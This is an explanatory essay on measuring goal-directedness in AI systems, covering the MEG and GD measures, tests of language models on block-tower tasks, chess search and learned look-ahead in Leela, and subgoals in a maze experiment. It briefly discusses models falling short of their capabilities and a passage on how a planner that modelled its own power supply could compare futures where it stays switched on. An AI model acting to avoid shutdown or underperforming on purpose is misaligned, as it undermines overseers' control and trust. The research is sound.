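Multiplying a utility function by a constant does not change MEG. This is sensible because a mouse that gets 2 for cheese and −2 for none has the same preferences as one that gets 1 and −1. If the observer had fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would have improved the prediction score for a mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour had not changed. MEG avoids this because the best β halves when the utilities double.

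The constant β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. We can predict its moves by assuming it avoids the cheese just as well as we can predict the other mouse's moves by assuming it seeks the cheese. To avoid cheese every time, a mouse has to respond to where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score for avoidance can multiply MEG by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance. The unsigned version helps with the chess player who loses every game, because his MEG for winning is near 0 if he moves almost at random and high if he carefully picks the worst move each time.

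MEG is 0 for any outcome the system cannot affect. If the cheese is behind glass, both moves have the same expected utility. The formula in step 2 then gives each move a probability of one half whatever β is, which is no better than a random guess. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number also yields 0 for this reason, even though every system maximises it.

### Longer tasks and the choice of variables

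The highest possible MEG is the sum of ln n over all the decisions, which is 0.69 for one two-way choice and 6.9 for ten. A less reliable system can therefore score higher if it makes more decisions. If a mouse faces ten such corridors and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 1.9, well above the 0.69 of a mouse that made a single perfect choice. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as natural, since more decisions provide more evidence that the behaviour isn't random. But it means raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable. One could divide each score by its maximum, which gives 28% for the unreliable mouse in one corridor or ten, but the result no longer reflects how long the mouse kept going.

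MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program had to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blew it upwards. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when the goal was three squares long. A longer goal is easier to reach, so more policies succeed, and success is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for the goal. The researchers also used a neural network to look for the utility function that best explained each policy. Measured this way, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every goal size, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal limited to those squares explained its path better than the full goal did.

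Mistakes lowered the score steeply. A policy that departed from the best move about a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the single goal square, probably because the model in step 2 assigns a much lower probability to disastrous mistakes than to harmless ones, and this policy made both equally often. MEG therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

MEG also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the utility function. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be informative. An observer who fails to measure the one outcome a system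 pursues may find a low MEG, so a low score does not prove that the system has no goal.

One of their theorems implies, for example, that if a system can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. An observer can therefore detect a long-range goal without waiting to see how things turn out. But MEG alone cannot show whether tomorrow's state is the system's final goal or only a subgoal.

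### Separating effort from ability

A system may do badly at a task because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures, MEG among them, fail to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses its capabilities to reach the goal it has been given:

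GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R_actual is the system's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the average result the system would get if it fully used its capabilities. Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model can measure blocks well enough to average 18 cm if it fully uses this ability. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its GD is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. The calculation doesn't use the 19 cm that a perfect builder might average, so a model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the capabilities it has.

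R_full can't be observed directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing each skill separately. In the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement was off by about 10%, so a model had to measure repeatedly to be accurate. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was their estimate of R_full.

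In the first of three other tasks, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Each task involved only three to five blocks.

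Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of a GD of 1 on at least some tasks, particularly those that involved measuring. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without measuring again.

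Goal-directedness (GD) scores differed from ordinary task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their GD was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD reflects a stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its estimated capability.

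An alternative explanation is that models get worse at everything as the text they are working with grows longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they organised the same work themselves, so length alone does not explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short. A model might then be pursuing brevity effectively at the expense of the tower, which GD would not capture because it measures only pursuit of the assigned goal.

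The method also assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the full task. If a model is just as careless in both, R_full is too low and its GD too high. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, raises two further serious problems. First, performance on most tasks does not follow neatly from performance on separable parts. Second, scores were already close to the test's ceiling, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, so the test could not show whether the far more capable models released since are more goal-directed.

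In *Push Your Agent* (2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues asked language-model agents to produce a set number of distinct, valid items and checked whether they carried on until they had finished. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the number was 100. This shortfall resembles the missing measurements in the block tasks. However, like METR's time horizon, which concerns the length of tasks an AI can complete, the test measures success without dividing it by ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports keeping success and ability separate, reporting that models with similar capabilities but different tendencies, such as aversion to risk, differ predictably in task performance.

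### A weak but devoted mouse and a strong but slack one

MEG and GD can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. For example, one mouse has such a poor sense of smell that it identifies the cheese's side correctly only 60% of the time, but it always goes to the side it identifies. Another mouse always smells which side the cheese is on but goes there only 80% of the time. Let the result R be the share of trials in which a mouse gets the cheese, so that R_random is 0.5.

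| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but devoted | 60% | 0.02 | (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 1 |
| Strong but slack | 80% | 0.19 | (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 |

The weak mouse's MEG is low because the calculation starts from where the cheese really is. The observer could instead start from what the mouse smells. Assuming that the mouse goes where the cheese probably is then predicts its every move, and its MEG rises to 0.69, above the slack mouse's 0.19. So Everitt and colleagues' criticism holds only for limits that the observer leaves out of the model. But to include them, the observer has to know how good the mouse's sense of smell is, which is the same kind of information that GD requires.

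The version of MEG in the table is more useful for predicting how much cheese a mouse will take, since the slack mouse takes more. GD is better for deciding whether to improve a mouse's abilities or its motivation. Neither measures agency as a whole. A working thermostat always does everything its mechanism allows, so its GD is 1, but no one would conclude that it has more agency than the slack mouse.

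### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their counterexamples involve goals that a system cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering at random do equally well. Other examples are a stone that "craves" cheese and a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

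MEG is 0 in all these cases if the observer's model includes the fact that the actions make no difference. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the maximum, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true but harmless, because if no behaviour could reveal a goal in one situation, the observer should test the system in another. They suggest that GD might handle such cases by taking account of a system's limited capabilities. But the stone's GD is undefined, because its best possible result equals the random one and the formula divides by zero.

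Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or want to store it for later. An experiment can distinguish any two of these, for example by offering yellow wax or by feeding the mouse first. But the list of possible descriptions is endless, so no set of experiments can single out one. A measurement can show at most that one description predicts better than the others tested. That is often enough for practical purposes, as when a farmer protecting a cheese store doesn't need to know whether mice would also steal wax.

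Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of the first, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This makes it hard in practice to measure goals among many interacting systems. The problem is less serious if the observer already knows how the second mouse behaves, because the observer can then treat that mouse as part of the first one's environment. This shortcut fails if the second mouse changes its behaviour in response.

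Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can show how goal-directed it is. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the networks only sorted data points into two groups and never acted on an environment, and a different method of reading them might have succeeded. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with readings of internal activity.

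Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement describes how well a system fits the observer's model, rather than a property of the system alone. That seems right, but as with Abel and colleagues' reference frames, the result isn't arbitrary, because two observers who use the same model and data will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to watch systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence. Researchers would still have to decide what the system is persisting at, so the problem of how to describe a goal remains.

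### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that favour the observer. The observer sees every decision and its results, knows what the system is trying to maximise, and knows that it has correctly learned the effects of its decisions in its original conditions. But the observer does not know the system's world model, which is its picture of what causes what.

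Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to keep as many patients healthy as possible. Two patients in five have a certain blood pressure. Now suppose that doctors want to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The existing data show how the two patients in five respond to each treatment at that pressure, but contain nothing about how the other three would respond if the drug changed theirs. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data equally well and fill this gap differently:

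| World model | Healthy with A | Healthy with B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

No amount of further observation under the old conditions would show which model the AI has. The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could have been anything from −1 to 1, but the data narrow it to between −0.4 and 0.8. That range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer still cannot rule out either choice.

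Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data. Watching the system in several environments narrows the possible choices further, as does knowing something about which factors influence which. If the observer and the AI know only that blood pressure will work differently, but not how, the observer can never rule out any choice.

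MEG has a similar weakness, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest changing the conditions and measuring again, because a system's real goal should still predict its behaviour when a goal that merely coincided with the real one no longer does.

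Uncertainty about the goal widens the range again. Suppose the medical AI is maximising its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases that the measure counts as healthy. B's advantage by the AI's own standard could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the range goes back to −1 to 1, and the behavioural data do nothing to narrow it. The program that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level is an example.

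## Planning, and how chess programs look ahead

Doctors could not predict the medical AI's choice without knowing its world model. But programmers write a traditional chess program's world model by hand, and anyone can read it, so chess programs are the clearest example of planning.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described how a computer could do this. The program first needs a model of the moves, which takes a position and a legal move and returns the position that follows. In Shannon's design, a position is mainly a list of 64 numbers, one for each square, with 0 for an empty square, 1 to 6 for the white pieces and −1 to −6 for the black ones. To move a white rook, the program sets the square the rook leaves to 0 and the square it reaches to 4. A program with only this model can play legal chess by choosing moves at random. Shannon played a few games against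 that strategy and usually checkmated it within four or five moves.

The program can apply the model repeatedly to build a tree of every legal move, every reply to it, and so on. In principle it could follow every branch to the end of the game and play perfectly. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 continuations from the starting position, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A real program has to stop after a certain number of steps, called its look-ahead depth, and estimate how good the positions it has reached are.

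Shannon's example of such an estimate mostly counts pieces. It has the form:

f = Σ w × (n_White − n_Black) + smaller terms

The sum covers the six types of piece, where n is the number of that type a side has left and w is the value of each one. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5, a queen 9 and a king 200. The king is worth more than all the other terms together, so no gain in pieces can make up for being checkmated. The smaller terms cover things like weak pawns and how many moves each side has available.

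### Working back to the present move

The program still has to use these estimates to choose a move. The usual method is minimax, which assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three possible replies to each. Chess programmers call one move by one side a ply, so this tree is two plies deep. The table gives the evaluation of the nine end positions from White's point of view. The lowest value for each White move comes from Shannon's example, and the other numbers are illustrative.

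| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +3 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +5 | 0 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the best position in the table, with White the equivalent of a queen ahead. But Black chooses the reply, and Black's second reply leaves White seven points behind. Each of White's moves is therefore worth only its lowest number, and White plays the move whose lowest number is highest:

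max(min(4, 1, 2), min(9, −7, 3), min(−6, 5, 0)) = max(1, −7, −6) = 1

So White plays A. In a deeper tree, the program starts at the last ply and works back in the same way, taking the lowest number when it is Black's turn and the highest when it is White's.

Stopping at a fixed depth can mislead the program. If the last move in a branch is White's queen taking Black's queen, the evaluation counts White as a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore proposed following captures and checks until the position is fairly quiet before evaluating it. Shannon also noted that such a program will readily sacrifice its queen if the search finds that this leads to checkmate. However, a checkmate one ply beyond the end of the search does not affect the program's choice.

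### What alpha-beta pruning saves

Minimax evaluates many positions that cannot affect its choice. In the table, once the program knows that A is worth +1, it can stop examining B when it reaches the reply worth −7, because B is then worth at most −7 whatever the third reply is worth. It can reject C after a single reply. The program therefore evaluates six positions instead of nine and still plays A. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and it always gives the same result as a full minimax search to the same depth.

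The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had tried Black's best reply to B first, it would have needed only five evaluations. With 35 legal moves in every position, a two-ply search needs at least 69: all 35 replies to the best move, and one reply to refute each of the other 34. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the general formula for the best case, with b moves in each position and a depth of n plies:

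b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean that n/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. At 35 moves per position and a depth of four, a full search evaluates 35⁴ = 1,500,625 end positions, while alpha-beta needs only 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 at best. If it examines moves in the worst possible order, it saves nothing. In the best case, alpha-beta needs about three million evaluations to reach a depth of eight, twice as many as the full search needs for a depth of four.

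Real programs come fairly close to the best case. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, cite chess programs whose trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum size. In their own measurements, the first move a program tried was enough to cut a branch short about nine times in ten when a cut was possible. They also point out that different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position. A program looking nine plies ahead can store positions it has already searched and so reduce even the minimum tree to about a quarter of its size.

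### Search guided by a learned network

Deep Blue combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation that experts had designed and tuned, as did Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, uses a neural network instead of that expert knowledge. The network takes a position s and returns two results:

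(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a learned move preference, which gives each move a probability, and v is a learned evaluation, which estimates the outcome of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

AlphaZero uses both in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, and at each step it favours moves that have a high probability in p, have led to good evaluations so far and have had few visits. Suppose p gives a quiet move 60% and a queen sacrifice 5%. Most early simulations will follow the quiet move. If they keep reaching bad positions, the quiet move's average value falls and the search turns to the sacrifice. In a match, the program then plays the move with the most visits. This is still planning, because the choice depends on comparing the predicted results of different moves.

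AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. In 100 games against Stockfish at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The two programs ran on different hardware, but the result shows that a program can search far fewer positions than its opponent and still win if it chooses them well.

Silver and colleagues trained the network on games AlphaZero played against itself, bringing v closer to the result of each game and p closer to the share of visits the search had given each move. The network therefore learned to produce immediately an answer similar to the one the search had reached through many simulations. Similarly, a driver who has compared the motorway and the coast road often enough may come to take the quicker one without comparing them again.

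### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method. Its network can also play without any search, by choosing the move with the highest probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network alone has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which few human players reach. The paper investigates whether the network chooses moves purely by rules of thumb about the present position or also by representing future moves internally.

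Jenner and colleagues studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It processes a position in 15 successive layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Parts of each layer called attention heads carry information from one square to another. The researchers tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They wanted to know whether the network uses information about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

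Their first test was activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the winning move much less likely, the square must have held information that the network used. Some of the largest effects came from the square where the player would move a piece on their following turn, h4 in the example. In layer 10, patching this square had an average effect equivalent to reducing a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a reduction from 50% to only about 37%.

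Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the future move back to the square of the present one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads match the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from its future square, the effect was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

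Finally, they trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's activations. It identified the best move two turns ahead, the rook's move in the example, with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was only 15% accurate, so most of the information must have come from what the network had learned.

These experiments followed only one line of play in each puzzle, but planning requires comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for such comparison in 609 positions where the network was roughly equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to weigh the consequences of alternative moves, at least in some positions.

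Cruz also found information about moves up to the seventh ply, which is the player's own fourth move, counting the present one. The signal weakened with distance and was faint by the seventh ply. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found carried information back from the fifth ply as well as the third, but its importance varied greatly with the type of position and was greater when checkmate was near.

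### Planning or pattern recognition

*Evidence against learned search*, an online essay, argues that we would also expect these results if Leela had learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach a certain square, without calculating what happens after the sacrifice. The essay tests this on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. But it was more successful when the checkmate was further away, whereas people and search programs find longer checkmates harder. It also gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the checkmate problems it solved, compared with 30% in those it did not, as if it often found the right move without recognising that it was winning.

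The essay acknowledges that the network may combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. A researcher on Jenner's team replied that the network may have solved many of these very hard problems by luck, because the winning move also looked natural. The team had excluded puzzles that a weaker network could solve from its own selection to reduce this problem. But the researcher agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. The network's greater difficulty with short checkmates is also weak evidence against look-ahead, because composers may give shorter problems more surprising first moves, as the essay suggests.

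Cruz says his experiments cannot settle whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The difference may be one of degree. Leela's network lies somewhere between a table that lists the right move for every position, which involves no planning, and an exhaustive tree search, which is pure planning. If the predicted consequences of two moves affect which one the network chooses, it does some planning by the definition used here, even if it learned to do so by recognising patterns and does not generate and score a tree as Shannon's program would.

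### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

Even if a network can look ahead, it may not use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 in a similar selection of puzzles that the network solved, so the failure is not rare.

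Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those take the winning side only two moves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. Future moves affected the probability of the right move, and a probe could identify the move after next with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's evaluation was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose.

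The right move was usually forceful, and 87% of the solutions involved giving up material, but the network chose a quiet move in 68% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers had learned a preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they steered the network by changing its activations in a chosen direction while it ran. When they made it give less weight to the opponent's threats near the end of its processing, it recovered the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

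This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failure, though it may not explain all of it. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues also say they do not know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

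*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They traced the low initial probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. This is a single detailed case, but it fits what Sandmann and colleagues found in thousands of positions.

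Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the possibility that training had taught the network to prefer safe moves even in these puzzles. They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The complete chess engine can still find the right move if it searches for long enough, although the network's mistaken preference makes this take longer.

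The forgotten puzzles show that to predict a system's behaviour, an observer has to know how much its planning mechanism influences the final choice, not just that the mechanism exists. Shannon's program always plays the move its search selects. In Leela's network, other learned tendencies also influence the choice, and they override look-ahead in thousands of positions. This is a problem for definitions of an optimizer that depend on finding a search inside the system. It also means that a bad move does not prove that the network was unable to find the good one.

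### A world that contains only the board

A chess program's plans concern only chess, however well it plans. Shannon's description of a position includes the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes a similarly narrow representation, made up of the pieces, castling rights, possible en passant captures and the board's orientation. Neither includes the computer, the room or the person playing against the program.

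A minimax program models its opponent only as a rule for choosing the lowest number in the tree. A human player might notice that her opponent is tired or nervous and choose a complicated position in the hope of a mistake. A minimax program that uses only the position chooses the same move against a tired beginner as against a world champion. AlphaZero learned its evaluation from games against itself, but that evaluation still receives no information about its current opponent's mood.

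A chess program's search also leaves out the computer it runs on. If someone announces that they will switch the computer off in ten minutes, the announcement cannot change the program's choice of move, because its search tree contains no branch in which the computer is off and no move that could prevent it. A person in a similar position might try to win faster or persuade them to wait. Searching forty plies ahead instead of four would not help the program, because the extra plies would contain only more chess positions.

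This limit comes from the program's model, since minimax can work with any model that specifies actions and their results. If programmers included the computer's power supply in the model, along with actions that affected it, the same search could compare futures in which the computer stayed on with futures in which it turned off. Without such a change, a program can become much better at planning a chess game without being able to plan anything else.

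## Choosing subgoals and setting final goals

Shannon's chess program chooses a move by comparing the sequences of moves that could follow each option. People seldom plan a journey that way. Someone who wants to have lunch at her grandmother's house on Sunday first decides to take the train, which gives her the subgoal of getting a ticket, and works out the smaller steps later.

A subgoal is a state that a system seeks because it helps achieve a further end, and that the system would stop seeking if it no longer helped. For example, a traveller who is looking for a ticket stops looking if a friend offers her a lift.

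Some things look like subgoals from outside but are not. When a traveller's train crosses a river, an observer could treat the bridge as a milestone, but she is not trying to cross the river. If she turns toward the station out of habit on a day when she has agreed to drive, reaching the station is not a subgoal either. A means can also become a proxy that replaces the goal it served. Suppose she began collecting the railway's loyalty points to make her visits cheaper, and now takes trips she does not want in order to collect more. The same can happen to a program if its training rewards an intermediate step as well as the final result.

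Two changes to the situation help to tell these apart:

| | The state stops helping | Something blocks the usual way to it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | The system stops seeking it | It looks for another way, or another means |
| Milestone | Nothing changes | It makes no effort to reach the state |
| Habit | The system carries on | It repeats the usual movements or stops |
| Proxy that has become an end | The system carries on | It looks for another way |

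Psychologists test animals in a similar way, by making a reward worthless.

### Means-ends analysis and hierarchical planning

The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon described a general method for finding subgoals, called means-ends analysis. *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* recounts that they developed it while building a program called the General Problem Solver, and set it out in their book *Human Problem Solving* in 1972. Applied to the Sunday lunch, it works like this:

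1. Find an important difference between the present state and the goal. The traveller is at home, and her grandmother lives 200 kilometres away.
2. Find an action that reduces this kind of difference. Taking a train would.
3. If the action is not yet possible, make the missing condition a subgoal and return to step 1. To board the train she needs a ticket, to buy the ticket she needs her phone, and her phone's battery is flat.

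So she first plugs in a charger. This brings her no closer to her grandmother, and only the chain of subgoals explains why she does it.

Hierarchical planning starts with a rough plan for the whole task and fills in the details later. A traveller might first decide to take a train to the city, then a bus to the village, and walk the short distance that remains. She then looks up times and platforms for the train, but can wait until she is on her way to find out where the bus stops.

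The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how briefly a subgoal can be useful. The player has to move a stack of discs from peg A to peg C, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. LibreTexts' *Means–Ends Analysis* gives the solution for any number of discs: move all but the largest to peg B, move the largest to C, then move the others from B to C. With three discs this takes seven moves, of which the first three put two discs on B and the last three take them off again. Having discs on B is useful only until the largest disc has moved, so a player who came to value it for its own sake would never finish the puzzle.

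In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) thought that means-ends analysis could describe the structure of human thinking in general, but needed an account of how people improve with practice. Practice can also turn a subgoal into a habit, as when a commuter walks to the station without thinking about where she is going.

### Why subgoals make long plans affordable

Suppose a plan takes n steps and there are b possible actions at each one. A search through every sequence has to consider bⁿ of them. If the planner knows intermediate states that divide the plan into k equal parts, it can search each part separately, which takes only

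k × b^(n/k)

With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹², or a trillion, different twelve-step plans. Two intermediate states, used as subgoals, divide the plan into three parts of four steps each, with 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 sequences in total.

This assumes that the planner already has the right two intermediate states. Suppose instead that it has 100 candidates for each. It searches four steps ahead from the start, from each candidate for the first state, and from each candidate for the second. That makes 201 searches of 10,000 sequences each, or about two million sequences in total, which is still roughly 500,000 times fewer than a trillion.

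Subgoals can also lead to worse plans. Splitting a plan into parts works well only if the parts don't interfere with each other. For example, a traveller who spends all her money on the train can't pay for the bus. A badly chosen subgoal may also make a plan longer than necessary, or impossible.

### Whether chess programs have subgoals

A chess program that uses a standard tree search can take control of the centre without representing that aim. If its evaluation counts only pieces, it may still occupy the centre, because pieces there tend to have more moves and so win more material. A commentator who says the program is fighting for the centre is then describing a milestone that the commentator has noticed in its play.

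Suppose the programmer adds a bonus for pawns in the centre. The program then seeks central control, but the bonus stays the same when the centre no longer matters. Central control is therefore more like the loyalty points than the train ticket, although the program will give it up for anything that scores higher, such as checkmate. Leela's network is harder to classify. Inside the network, information about a rook's later checkmate affects whether it plays the knight sacrifice that makes the checkmate possible, which is roughly what we would expect if it represented a subgoal. Still, a program can plan many moves ahead and beat any human without representing any subgoals.

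### A key that is sometimes useful

One experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes close to applying the definition directly. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a target square, one move at a time. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to collect a key first. In others, the researchers removed the door but left the key. Another set had two equally short routes to the target, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared these with the same mazes without the key. They ran about 100 trials of each kind.

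| Maze | Reached the target | Picked up the key | Moves that were optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| No door, key useless | 98.9% | 17% | 97.2% |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Two equal routes, no key | 75.5% | – | 74.3% |

The difference between the top two rows is consistent with fetching the key being a real subgoal. The model always fetched the key when it needed it, and left it alone in 83% of trials when it didn't need it. A system that simply tended to pick up keys would have taken it about as often in both cases.

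The rest of the results fit an attraction to objects that look like goals. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal and some of those would have gone toward the key by chance. The two-route mazes provide stronger evidence. With no preference, the model should have taken the route with the key about half the time, but it collected the key in 67.3% of trials. Collecting the key did not make its path longer. Its success rate was about four percentage points lower than in the mazes without a key, but with so few trials that difference could easily be due to chance.

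The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that it does not always suppress this association when it is irrelevant to the task. This could be a habit or a weak proxy goal. Putting the useless key behind an obstacle would help distinguish the two, since only a system with the key as a goal would work out a way around it.

### What the probes found

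The researchers also trained probes to read a map of the maze from the model's activations. The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It nearly always marked the target's true position, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well, and it was poor at locating walls. Even in the largest mazes, its best estimate of the target's position was on average less than two squares off. The model therefore seems to hold an imprecise map that includes the information most important for the task.

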